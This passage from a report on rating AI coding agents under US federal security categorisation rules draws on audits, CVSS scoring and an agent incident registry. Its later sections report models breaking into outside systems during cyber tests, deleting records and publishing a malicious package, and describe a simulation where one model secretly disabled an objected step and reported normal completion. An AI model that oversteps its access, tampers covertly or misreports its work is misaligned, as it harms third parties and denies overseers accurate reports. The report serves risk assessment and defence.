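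CNSS lists each control in a table with nine columns, one for each level of each objective. A system needs every control marked in any of its three columns. If *B* stands for a set of controls, the two methods give the coding agent:

FIPS 200: *B*(high)

CNSSI 1253: *B*(confidentiality, moderate) ∪ *B*(integrity, high) ∪ *B*(availability, moderate)

The symbol ∪ means that the agency combines the sets and counts any control that appears in more than one of them once.

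CNSS also forbids managers to change a category to get stronger or weaker controls. They must instead adjust the controls and record the reason. The benefits agency would benefit from adopting the same rule. If it lowered the coding agent's integrity level to avoid the cost of the high baseline, the next reviewer would have a false estimate of the harm and no record of the exception.

US intelligence agencies used a separate level for each objective before CNSS issued these rules. Under the Director of Central Intelligence's *Protecting Sensitive Compartmented Information Within Information Systems*, the manual for directive DCID 6/3, officials rate each objective independently as basic, medium or high. Each objective has its own chapter of requirements. In the manual's example, a system with medium integrity and high availability takes the medium requirements from the integrity chapter and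 the high requirements from the availability chapter.

Confidentiality is always high under this manual, because every system it covers handles intelligence. The manual distinguishes between these systems using five protection levels, which depend on users' security clearances and their permission to see the information. Users include people who receive the system's output without reliable human review. This definition is useful for agents because it counts the public as users if an agent can email them and nobody checks the messages.

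The Director of Central Intelligence's manual also handles the dependence between objectives more precisely than FIPS 200. It rates integrity or availability high if its loss would harm confidentiality, so a rater must find an actual connection before raising a level. Rating code by the highest level of any system that runs it follows the same reasoning. Once the rater has traced these connections, applying a high-water mark across the objectives as well adds little.

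### The coding agent's controls under each method

The benefits agency is a civilian agency, so it must follow FIPS 200, and the coding agent is high overall. Under the national security rules, the same agent would need the high controls only for integrity. This selection from the CNSS tables shows how the lists differ:

| Control | Objectives it serves | FIPS 200: high overall | CNSS: (moderate, high, moderate) |
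|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that software is authentic before installing it | Integrity | Required | Required |
| Responding automatically when software or data has been altered | Integrity | Required | Required |
| Responding to unauthorised changes in settings | Integrity | Required | Required |
| Penetration testing, in which testers try to break in | All three | Required | Required |
| Keeping a second processing site ready to take over | Availability | Required | Not required |
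| Restoring components within a set time | Availability | Required | Not required |
| Backup power for a long outage | Availability | Required | Not required |
| Reviewing and verifying the erasure of storage media | Confidentiality | Required | Not required |
| Accepting input only from trusted sources and in approved formats | Integrity | Not required | Required |

For this category, the CNSS method leaves out at least 19 entries in NIST's high baseline. Sixteen of them serve only availability, and the other three, all about erasing storage media, serve only confidentiality. Many other high-level controls stay because they serve integrity as well as another objective. Penetration testing, for example, is marked as high for each objective, so a high rating on any one of them is enough to require it.

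The savings are therefore limited. At moderate availability the agency still needs a second processing site, but doesn't have to keep it ready to take over. A national security system may need more controls in total, because CNSS adds some to NIST's baselines. It adds them on the assumption that hostile insiders exist and that skilled attackers may already be inside the system. One added control restricts shared accounts and applies at every level of confidentiality and integrity. It would help the benefits agency tell whether a payment hold came from the coding agent or a programmer.

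The last control in the table would be hard for the coding agent to meet, because anyone can write the tickets it reads. If a separate model without tools passed on only a claim number, the agency could at least check its format. CNSS also adds a control called injection prevention at every integrity level. Programmers can meet this control for a database, but not reliably for a language model. A rater can therefore find the right control in the tables but have no complete way to implement it.

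The high integrity controls would not catch every bad patch either. An authenticity check shows that software came from the expected source and that nobody altered it on the way. The patch that overstates payments by 0.5% would pass, because the agency approved and released it. Testing changes in a separate environment, which is also in NIST's high baseline, is more useful, but the agency still has to compare the calculated payments with the correct amounts, since the software would run without any visible fault.

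### Tailoring the high baseline

A civilian agency can still use some of the detail lost in the overall impact level. Federal tailoring guidance lets it weaken or remove a control that serves only one or two of the three objectives if those objectives are rated below the overall level. A risk assessment has to support the change, which must not weaken the protection of security information such as passwords. The benefits agency could use this rule to drop the requirement for a second site that is always ready.

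CNSS allows an agency to remove a control because the risk it addresses is absent, but not because the agency lacks the money or staff to carry it out. If the agency lacks those resources, the control still applies, and the agency has to document the gap so that senior officials can decide whether to accept the risk.

The agency should also check whether a level depends on a control it plans to drop. The coding agent's availability is moderate because the agency expects to rebuild the production database from an offline copy within two days. The 16 availability controls that drop out under the national security rules include a test in which staff restore a sample of the backup data. If the agency dropped this test too, it might not discover that the copy was unusable until it had to rebuild the database. It should keep the test, even though the test nominally belongs to a higher availability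 level.

Tailoring works only if the security plan records all three levels. If the plan lists only "high-impact system", a later reviewer has no basis for deciding which controls are excessive. The benefits agency should record (moderate, high, moderate) next to the overall level, and the conditions each rating depends on.

### A formula that counts every impact

A single number doesn't have to be a maximum. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security staff use to compare software flaws, counts all three impacts. In version 3.1, an impact of none is worth 0, a low impact 0.22 and a high impact 0.56. If *C*, *I* and *A* are the values for confidentiality, integrity and availability, the combined impact is:

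1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

One high impact alone gives 0.56, two give 0.806 and three give 0.915, because each further high impact closes 56% of the remaining distance to 1. Taking the maximum rating would give 0.56 in all three cases. EchoLeak's three impact ratings (high, low and none) come to 0.657. The full score also depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw.

Version 4.0 drops this formula. It sorts combinations of ratings into 270 groups, gives each group a score based on expert judgements of severity, and adjusts scores slightly within each group. For the vulnerable system, a high impact on both confidentiality and integrity belongs in the most severe class. Any other combination that includes a high impact belongs in the next class.

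Version 4.0 also rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. An agent's rating record could usefully do the same. The coding agent's own servers contain little that the agency could not replace, and nearly all the serious harm would be to the payments system and the production database.

Neither version would be a good replacement for the federal category, because an agency choosing controls needs to know which objective is at risk. A combined impact of 0.56 could mean a serious leak, error or outage, and each calls for different protection. A single number is more useful to a security team with 500 known flaws that must decide which to repair first, and a formula that counts every impact gives that team a finer ranking than a maximum would.

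### Two hundred agents with the same fault

Taking the maximum can also give too low a rating. Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency has 200 local offices and gives each one an agent that orders supplies. Each agent pays with a card that the bank limits to $20,000. If an agent spent the full $20,000 on useless goods that the office couldn't return, the agency would lose that amount. This is far below its $500,000 limit for a minor loss, so each agent's integrity rating is low.

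All 200 agents use the same instructions, which the head office updates. A faulty update leads every agent to spend its full limit with the wrong supplier before anyone notices:

200 × $20,000 = $4 million

This is a significant loss by the agency's definitions, so the impact is moderate. But the high-water mark of 200 low ratings is low, and it would still be low for 2,000 such agents, which could together lose $40 million.

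The missing step is to add up the losses that one event could cause. For an event *e*, such as a faulty update:

total loss(*e*) = the sum of the losses from every agent that *e* affects

The rater works this out for each plausible event and bases the level on the largest total. At $20,000 each, 25 agents reach $500,000, so the impact is no longer low. With 251 agents, the total passes $5 million and the impact becomes high. The agency could therefore move from moderate to high by giving agents to 51 more offices, even if no individual agent changed.

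The losses add up only if the agents can fail together. An error in one office's list of suppliers affects one agent, so the low rating is correct for that event. But agents often share a model, instructions, tools or a source of text. The company that hosts the model might replace it with a version that misreads quantities. A supplier might plant an instruction in a catalogue that all the agents read. The rater needs to identify which agents each of these events could affect, but does not need to estimate how likely the events are.

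Clerks can also share a mistake, for example after a misleading memo from the head office. But 200 clerks would read the memo on different days, and some would probably question it, so the agency would have time to correct it. Copies of one model with the same instructions are more likely to make the same error, and they can all make it within the same hour.

Existing guidance allows this calculation but doesn't require it. Under the rule for shared infrastructure from Stine and colleagues, a common service takes the high-water mark of the systems it supports, which would again be low. But they also let an agency rate a system higher than its parts, for example because many other systems depend on it. The benefits agency can therefore rate the service that distributes instructions as moderate for integrity and leave the 200 agents at low. The stronger controls would then apply to the component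 that can cause the larger loss.

One suitable control is to send each update to ten offices a week before the rest. If the update were faulty and staff noticed within that week, the agency would lose at most $200,000. Like any safeguard, this delay does not lower the level.

The delay from outages can grow faster than the number of agents that stop. If one office's agent stops, staff from a neighbouring office can help with the orders. But if the company that hosts the model has an outage, all 200 agents stop and no office has staff to spare, so the delay could be much more than 200 times the delay when one agent stops. The agency should therefore rate the loss of the hosting service directly, based on what would happen if every agent that depends on it stopped on the same day, including the coding agent if it uses the same company.

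### Official guidance for agents

NIST plans to use overlays to adjust its controls for agents. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September told federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The planned uses still include ordinary assistants and predictive models, not only systems more capable than people.

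Two of the five planned overlays concern agents, but the project's page had no draft of either on 20 October. An agency that deploys an agent at the end of 2026 therefore has to tailor the controls itself.

Agencies apply an overlay only after the rating, so even a good overlay for agents would not correct a level that was set too low. It is also unclear whether the overlay for several agents will cover a case like the 200 ordering agents, which share instructions but never work together.

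In version 2 of its tailoring guide for AI systems in general, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) states that all its systems must follow the CNSS method, whether or not they are national security systems. A coding agent that maintained military pay software would therefore keep three separate levels, while the same agent at the civilian benefits agency would be rated high overall.

In DoD, an AI system's levels depend on its mission, the effect of a failure and the information involved, so there are no fixed levels for AI. The guide describes confidentiality and integrity as often the main concerns, with availability mattering when people need timely information during operations. It also recommends checking the system's outputs over time, and at least whenever an official renews its approval, for new types of information or signs that it needs a different level. These checks would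 catch a coding agent that had begun to write summaries more sensitive than its sources.

The guide treats a model as a component of a system. Staff assess the model, then add the results to the approval documents for the infrastructure that runs it. This supports drawing the boundary around the whole deployment. DoD maps known kinds of attack to controls in the CNSS tables and arranges them by stage, from design to monitoring. Teams choose the controls that suit their system. Because the lists are organized by stage, a team still has to work out what an agent's access to payments or live databases requires.

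### Useful controls outside every baseline

NIST's catalogue already contains some controls that suit agents but are not in any baseline, even for systems rated high on all three objectives. Their columns in the CNSS tables are blank, so an agency gets them only if it adds them itself.

One control is a limit on how long a process may run without supervision. Few conventional programs need this, because a program such as a payroll calculation repeats the same steps however long it runs. An agent chooses new actions as it goes, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. If the benefits agency stopped the coding agent after an hour unless a programmer had checked its work, an error causing 10,000 wrong holds an hour would stop after about 10,000 holds instead of continuing for two days.

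Another control is dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve the deletion of backups. If PocketOS's storage service had enforced this, the agent might not have been able to delete the backups by itself. A third is to run code in a protected environment, which would limit what an agent's commands could reach while it tests a patch.

The benefits agency should add all three controls to the high baseline and record why. They would be most effective at limiting the harm from holds and deletions. The time limit would do little about a faulty patch, because the payments software keeps running the patch after the agent has stopped.

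## Checking a rating against errors that auditors have found

The benefits agency now has a security category of (moderate, high, moderate) and a list of controls, but it has not yet checked the rating for mistakes. Large US agencies have an inspector general, whose office audits the agency independently. Several of these offices have compared their agency's ratings with the federal rules. The audits covered ordinary databases and networks, not AI agents, but raters could easily make the same mistakes with an agent.

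### A patient-advocate system at Veterans Affairs

Patient advocates at Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals record veterans' complaints in a system called PATS-R. More than 25,000 people had accounts in May 2025, and the system connects to VA's main patient record system, which is rated high. VA OIG's *Audit of Security and Access Controls for the Patient Advocate Tracking System-Replacement* (2026) describes how PATS-R came to be rated low.

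In January 2023 the owner of PATS-R, its security officer and a privacy officer assessed the system and recommended a high rating, but VA's technology office kept the rating at low. In November 2023 VA moved the system to a cloud platform under a different office. The move should have led to a new rating, but the owner did not do one and later could not explain why. The team taking over had asked for the memo recording the system's security category, but none existed.

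The technology office regarded PATS-R as a minor application that inherited its controls from the platform. VA's procedures require such an application to be rated low or moderate before it can go on the network, so PATS-R could not have gone on the network as a minor application with a high rating. The auditors do not say whether this requirement influenced anyone.

After the auditors questioned the low rating in March 2025, VA raised it to moderate. Officials assumed that a moderate rating was high enough because the system restricted access to medical records by role. But that restriction is a safeguard, and safeguards should not lower an impact level. The restriction also did not work. One user who had changed jobs and no longer needed medical records could still open them after a coordinator set his account to hide them. VA demonstrated a fix in December 2025.

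The auditors also surveyed a random sample of 261 users, of whom 190 replied. Of the 186 who answered the question, 144 (77%) had not known that PATS-R gave access to medical records, and 89% said that losing this access would not affect their work at all. However, 97 of 175 people said they used PATS-R to access medical records, while only 20 of 186 said they could view records directly in it or had ever done so. Some respondents may have confused PATS-R with another record system.

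VA OIG argues that moderate may still be too low, partly because the access restriction failed and staff did not review accounts consistently. Those failures make a leak more likely but not more harmful, so they don't justify a higher impact level. The medical records and the connection to a high-impact system are better reasons to raise it. When the audit came out in July 2026, VA had agreed to reconsider the level but had not finished.

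### Lists that leave something out

A rater who overlooks part of what a system can reach will probably underestimate the harm. TVA OIG's *Information Systems Categorization Process* (2019) examines how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, recorded connections between its critical systems. The records were adequate for four systems. For three others, they listed connections without naming the connected systems. Two more had connections to systems that the company had not fully rated, and the auditors could not confirm the connections of one. Staff said they considered how systems depend on one another when setting ratings, but they had mostly not written this down. The company agreed to improve its records.

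The Department of Agriculture had a similar gap. USDA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2007 Federal Information Security Management Act Report* (2007) found that 6 of 14 security plans described connections to other systems, but the department's official inventory listed none of those connections. The department's twice-yearly check of the inventory did not cover connections.

NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Information System Inventory* (2016) found no rating for 47 of the 67 systems in the National Archives' inventory. The agency's form for rating systems omitted some of the information types in the federal catalogue, and some system owners told auditors they had used their best judgement instead of the form. The inventory listed the agency's own network as low, but the technology office told the auditors it was moderate. When the auditors asked each part of the agency which systems it managed, they were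 given a total of 142, though they did not verify them all. The Archives agreed to complete the form and check every rating with the system's owner.

Sometimes the people who know what a system is for are not involved in rating it. EPA OIG's *EPA's Emergency Response Systems at Risk of Having Inadequate Security Controls* (2021) covers five systems that the Environmental Protection Agency rated without properly documenting its reasons. The mission owners and the chief information security officer took no part in the ratings. The agency's security training did not cover how to rate systems, and its guidance cited NIST without explaining the steps.

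The same error with the benefits agency's coding agent would be to describe it as a bug-fixing tool and leave out its database token. Asking the programmers may not help, since most of the VA users who answered did not know what their accounts could open. A better check is to sign in with the agent's credentials and record everything they give access to. The tester should also try one forbidden action for each restriction, such as changing a dummy record with a token that is supposed to be read-only. VA's auditors found the faulty restriction through a demonstration like this.

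The agency should then compare what the agent can access with what it has used over several months. Removing access the agent does not need reduces the possible harm and may lower the level. The agency can also look for unlisted agents by searching its invoices and network logs for companies that host models.

### High objectives under a moderate rating

USDA OIG also found ten systems with the wrong impact level in the department's tracking tool. One was rated moderate overall even though two of its objectives were high, contrary to the high-water mark rule. The auditors blamed weak oversight by the department. Applying the high-water mark requires no judgement about harm, so a simple formula in the tracking tool could have caught this error.

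A case at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages federal employment, is less clear. OPM OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Security Assessment and Authorization* (2020) examined 15 systems. OPM had rated two of them moderate, but had rated each of the two high for confidentiality or integrity on a separate worksheet for identifying its most valuable systems. OPM replied that the worksheet had a different purpose and had not led to any wrong ratings. The auditors accepted that the two processes could be separate, but noted that staff following OPM's template were supposed to adjust the security category after completing the worksheet. They asked for clearer guidance but did not ask OPM to change either rating. They also found that seven of the 15 ratings lacked required signatures, which OPM agreed to collect.

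A rater could make the Agriculture Department's mistake by entering the coding agent as moderate because two of its three levels are moderate. The OPM problem could arise if the benefits agency also filled in a separate AI risk form on which "high" had another meaning. The inventory should prevent the first error by calculating the overall level from the three ratings instead of letting anyone type it in. The agency should address the second by recording whether the other form affects the security category. Neither check would reveal an incorrect integrity level.

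### Ratings that nobody revisited

The Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA) Office of Inspector General examined 37 ratings and confirmed that staff had reviewed 32 of them within the three years that federal guidance allows. Staff had postponed reviewing three others because the systems were already rated low. They said they had reviewed the fourth without recording the date, and that the fifth system was due to be retired. TVA's policy did not include the three-year rule. Because of a backlog, another 75 websites, 19 systems related to private information and 46 parts of larger systems had not yet been rated.

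Checking low-rated systems last saves time if their ratings are right, but a system wrongly rated low will be among the last that anyone checks. This is a particular danger with agents, because many start as small trials. Suppose the coding agent had started with access only to public tickets and a copy of the code for a help page. A low rating would have been reasonable. If a programmer later gave it the database token to save time, that rating would be badly out of date, perhaps within a week of approval.

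To detect this, the agency can keep a list of the agent's tools, credentials, data sources and model version in the rating record. Software can compare the list with the live configuration every night and alert the rater to any difference. Other changes, such as staff cuts, won't show up in the configuration, so managers have to report them. These changes should prompt a new look at the coding agent's rating:

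| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| New tool | What the agent can now do; an email tool, for example, would let it send false instructions to claimants |
| New credential or wider permissions | Every system that the credential opens |
| New data source | Whether the data is sensitive, alone or combined with what the agent already reads |
| New model version | Whether the agent can be expected to do things that the rater had ruled out |
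| New instructions or longer memory | Which actions the instructions allow, and which records the agent keeps |
| More copies of the agent | The total loss if all the copies fail together |
| New use of its output | Which other systems run its patches or rely on its reports |
| Staff cuts | Whether programmers can still do the work without the agent |
| Change to a recorded condition | The level that depended on it; access to the offline backup, for example, would make availability high |
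| New host or owner | Whether the whole rating record still holds |
| Higher rating for a connected system | Every route from the agent to that system |
| Incident or near miss | Whether the rater had foreseen this kind of loss |

A new model version calls for a review, even though an impact level does not depend on how often a model makes mistakes. If the new version has the same tools and credentials, the levels will often stay the same. But a more capable model might find and use a credential that the old one overlooked, or break into a system that the rater left out because the agent had no credential for it. It might also work faster and so do more damage before anyone notices. If an outside company hosts the model, the agency should require notice of new versions, since otherwise it may not know that a review is due.

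### Owners who pay for a higher level

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control. According to DOT OIG, the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA's air traffic branch had never rated any of its information systems high until recently, although many were critical to safety. In August 2017 the FAA told managers it was raising 61 systems to high. Many of the systems' owners appealed to a review board in January 2018, and 50 of the 61 ended up high, according to *Audit Initiated of FAA's System Security Re-Categorizations*.

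The public documents do not give the owners' reasons for appealing, and the FAA audit that followed is heavily redacted. But later findings show why an owner might resist a higher level. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General finds weaknesses with FAA's security controls for high-impact systems* says that in 2021 the auditors counted 45 systems that the FAA had raised to high. They also found that the FAA was not holding the systems' owners responsible for fixing problems with the required controls. The article does not explain the drop from 50 systems to 45.

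The auditors examined the 45 systems again between October 2024 and January 2026. MeriTalk reports that 38 of them still lacked up-to-date documentation for the controls required at the high level. Some also lacked required controls. FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds* reports that the FAA blamed limited funding, technical constraints and the complexity of its operations. The agency said that many existing systems would need major changes or replacement, and it planned to carry out the auditors' recommendations by the end of 2026. More than eight years after the FAA decided that its ratings were too low, raising them had not brought all the required protection.

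At the benefits agency, the team that wants the coding agent might also have to pay for its controls. That team could argue that a programmer's approval of every patch justifies a moderate integrity rating, although approval is only a safeguard. To test for this pressure, the agency can give the same list of facts to a second rater from an office that neither uses nor pays for the agent, without revealing the first result. If the two raters disagree, they can compare their estimates step by step. The agency should also record who asked for any level to be lowered and why.

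Owners should still be able to appeal, because they often know their systems best. If an owner shows that the database rejects every write made with the agent's token, the rater may need to reconsider what the agent can reach.

### Ratings that are too high

A rating can also be too high, but none of the audits described here identifies a system that an agency had clearly overrated. This may be partly because auditors look mainly for missing protection, and an overprotected system is unlikely to cause an incident that draws their attention. Eleven of the FAA's 61 systems were not rated high after the appeals. The public documents do not show whether the FAA was wrong to propose a high rating for them or the board gave way to their owners.

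An agency could overrate an agent by copying the rating of another agent that uses the same model. For instance, a rater might assign the coding agent's high integrity level to the agent that maintains the parking page. Another mistake would be to count every system on the agency's network, including those the agent has no way to use.

For every moderate or high level, a reviewer asks which loss justifies it, how the agent could cause that loss, and which of the agency's limits the harm would exceed. A general statement that AI is unpredictable would not be enough to justify the level. The coding agent's high integrity level passes this test because the faulty rounding rule would cost more than the agency's limit for a significant loss.

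### How often ratings are wrong

These audits do not give an overall error rate for federal ratings. OPM OIG chose its 15 systems by judgement from an inventory of 47 and says the results do not apply to the rest. USDA OIG does not say how many ratings it checked to find the ten errors. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, the auditors counted overdue reviews and missing ratings, not wrong levels.

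The Environmental Protection Agency might have chosen suitable levels for its five systems even though it did not record good reasons for them. A complete, fully signed form could also contain a level that is far too low. Auditors could estimate an error rate by asking trained raters to reassess a random sample of systems without seeing the original levels, then counting the differences. Some differences would still reflect reasonable disagreement about words such as "serious".

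### Testing the rating against known agent failures

*The Agent Incident Registry* provides a second check, because its cases involve AI systems. Its compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 possible entries. Merging duplicates left 487, covering events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each entry must have a source and an exact quotation that supports it. A second person checked every entry but could see the first person's labels, so the check was not independent. The compilers acknowledge a conflict of interest, because their employer sells security products for agents.

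One entry in the registry can cover a single event, a campaign of attacks or a vulnerability, however many people it affected. The registry separates actual harm from harm only shown to be possible. Of the 487 entries, 184 (38%) involve actual harm, but that share depends heavily on where the entries come from. Actual harm occurred in 87 of the 92 failures that had no attacker, and in only 2 of the 199 entries from researchers or vendors responsibly disclosing a weakness. The registry therefore can't show how often agents fail. But the 92 failures without an attacker are a good reason to ask about accidents as well as attacks when rating an agent.

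The registry does not have enough information on financial losses, or on whether anyone could reverse the damage, to show whether an impact level is right. A rater can use it to check whether the list for a deployment includes the kind of loss that occurred and the route that led to it. In four of its cases, the result depends largely on how the rater makes the list:

| Case | Objective | If the rater lists only stored information | If the rater lists what the agent can reach |
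|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted a production database | Integrity and availability | Misses the loss if the database belongs to another system | Finds it through the agent's access to the database |
| EchoLeak could have exposed an organisation's files | Confidentiality | Misses files stored outside the assistant | Finds everything the assistant can retrieve |
| Copilot returned private code and working credentials from a cache | Confidentiality | Misses copies that another company holds | Finds them only by including caches |
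| Someone used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package | Integrity | May copy the catalogue's low level for credentials | Finds what someone could publish with the token |

This test is easier than predicting a failure because the rater already knows what happened. It still reveals a gap in the benefits agency's work. The agency listed the coding agent's context, memory, logs and screenshots as places where claimants' records might be, but not caches, which are temporary copies that software keeps to answer repeated requests faster. The company that hosts the model might hold such copies too. The agency should add caches to its list with a moderate confidentiality level. The overall security category would stay at (moderate, high, moderate), but the agency would know to ask the company what it stores and for how long.

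A stricter test would use only incidents that became public after the agency finished its rating. Twice a year, someone who did not write the rating could read new reports about coding agents and check whether the agency had listed each kind of loss and how it could happen. If either is missing, the agency should add it and check whether any of the three levels needs to change.

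## What the ratings miss about misaligned behaviour

An impact level measures the harm from a loss, whatever caused it. Wiping the benefits agency's production database delays claimants' money by two days, whether an intruder stole the token, a planted instruction misled the coding agent, or the agent deleted the records for ends that nobody intended. The best argument for using federal ratings on agents that may be misaligned is that the agency can rate the damage without first working out why the model acted that way.

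The reason for an agent's behaviour can be very hard to establish. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

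Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on and had been willing to risk harm to complete a task. If ratings depended on the cause, a rater would have had to redo them when the explanation changed. The affected company lost the same data under either explanation, and a federal rater would count the download under confidentiality and the deletion under both integrity and availability.

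The argument works only for harm that the rater has foreseen and can place under one of the three objectives. Harm from misaligned behaviour can be hard to foresee and hard to classify in this way, and the ratings also leave open its likelihood and scale.

### Two models with the same access

Suppose the benefits agency is choosing between two models for its coding agent. One secretly alters its work in about half of the tests where it objects to an instruction, and the other has never done so. With the same tools and credentials, both deployments would be rated (moderate, high, moderate) and need the same high baseline. An official who read only the security category would have no reason to prefer the better-behaved model.

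Models can differ this much, at least in simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the same fictional job as a research agent at an AI company. The project's leaders had overruled the agent's objections to an experiment, but the agent could still change the experiment's files. An auditing agent ran the scenario 20 times with each model, and GPT-5.5 sorted the transcripts by outcome.

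Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of its 20 runs and concealed it in 11. In one run, it disabled the step it had objected to and reported that the experiment had finished normally. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked detailed questions. Kimi K2.6 concealed one change, an unauthorised backup. The other ten models concealed no interference in 200 runs, though many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7.

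These rates would be a poor basis for an official rating. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model might fail in a scenario they didn't try. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test, so it might act differently in real use. The sample is also small enough that a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 16%, by the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars.

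Anthropic's own tests raise similar doubts. When the company recreated the situation behind its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to a real network. Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in Mythos 5 when it checked the model before release.

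The federal method leaves likelihood to the later risk assessment, and these results support keeping it there. If a good test score could lower the impact level, an agency might weaken its protection because of a figure that changes with the scenario and may not apply to the next version of the model. But the risk assessment still needs an estimate of how often the model misbehaves, and the federal rating process includes no instruction to ask for one.

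### Questions about a malicious adversary

The SP 800-60 questions are about how a malicious adversary could use a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability to do harm. In Anthropic's tests, the target was supposed to be a practice machine with a planted secret to find. A rater considering what an adversary could do with that secret would have seen little potential for harm and chosen a low level. But the harm came from the agents, which no adversary controlled.

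A good defence of the question is that an adversary in full control of an agent could do anything the agent could do by itself, so a rater who imagines that adversary has already covered the worst misaligned behaviour. Misaligned behaviour by the coding agent would lead to the same wrong holds, deletions and faulty patches that produced its current rating.

The defence works only if the rater assumes that the adversary has control of the agent. A misaligned agent can do harm without anyone taking control of it, but many raters will first ask how an outsider could do so. If the agent reads only trusted text and runs on servers that strangers can't use, they may conclude that no outsider could and choose a low level.

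The national security rules come closer to covering this case, because CNSS assumes that hostile insiders exist. Like an insider, an agent has valid credentials and may know the organisation's systems well. However, CNSS uses this assumption when it adds controls to the baselines, after the agency has chosen the three levels, so a rater could still set those levels too low.

"Hostile" is also a misleading description of the agents in Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, and some of the models tried to stop the task. The agents did harm because they kept trying to solve a difficult exercise. A rater who pictures an insider stealing for money or revenge might decide that a diligent coding agent poses no such danger.

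This is mainly a problem with the guidance, since the definitions in FIPS 199 don't mention an adversary. A rater can ask what would happen if the agent itself misused everything it can access.

### Reach that grows with ability

The benefits agency's list of what the coding agent can reach leaves out systems the agent would have to break into. This omission is harder to justify for the strongest models of late 2026.

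The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks to measure how well models can attack them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. In AISI's tests, it completed all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

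AISI then built a much harder network called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

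The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Even so, Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

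*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the evaluator Irregular, also reports a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class.

A new model can therefore extend a deployment's reach even if nobody gives the agent a new credential. Two of the benefits agency's levels depend on systems the coding agent has no credential for. Availability is moderate because the agent can't delete the offline copy of the database. If that copy is on a disconnected disk, a more capable model still can't reach it over the network. Confidentiality is moderate because the addresses of people hiding from violent partners are in a separate system. If that system is on the agency's network, a model that could break into it might leak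 the addresses and put lives at risk, which would raise the confidentiality level to high.

The rater then has to decide whether such a break-in "could be expected", as FIPS 199 requires, and the agent's ability to break in isn't enough to show that. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The constructed coding agent repairs payments software, and the company that hosts its model keeps the safeguards on. The agency can therefore leave confidentiality at moderate, but besides citing the missing credential, it now has to record why it doesn't expect the agent to break in.

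That is a judgement about how the model is likely to behave. The federal method is supposed to leave likelihood until after the rating, but for a highly capable agent, the rater already considers some of it when deciding how far the agent can reach.

A more capable model can pose a greater risk even if it misbehaves less often, because it can do more damage when it does. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview described it as both the company's best-aligned model and its greatest alignment risk. Ability and misbehaviour can also increase together. In simulations that AISI described in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

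### What a test environment should have been rated

Several tests in 2026 showed that agents could affect far more than the systems their evaluators meant them to attack. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* lists an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says that Astra, then an upcoming model, was not involved. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as having broken free of their constraints during hacking tests. Anthropic's models, however, did not have to break out to use the internet, because the connection was already open.

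In Anthropic's most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later found one more incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as these four.

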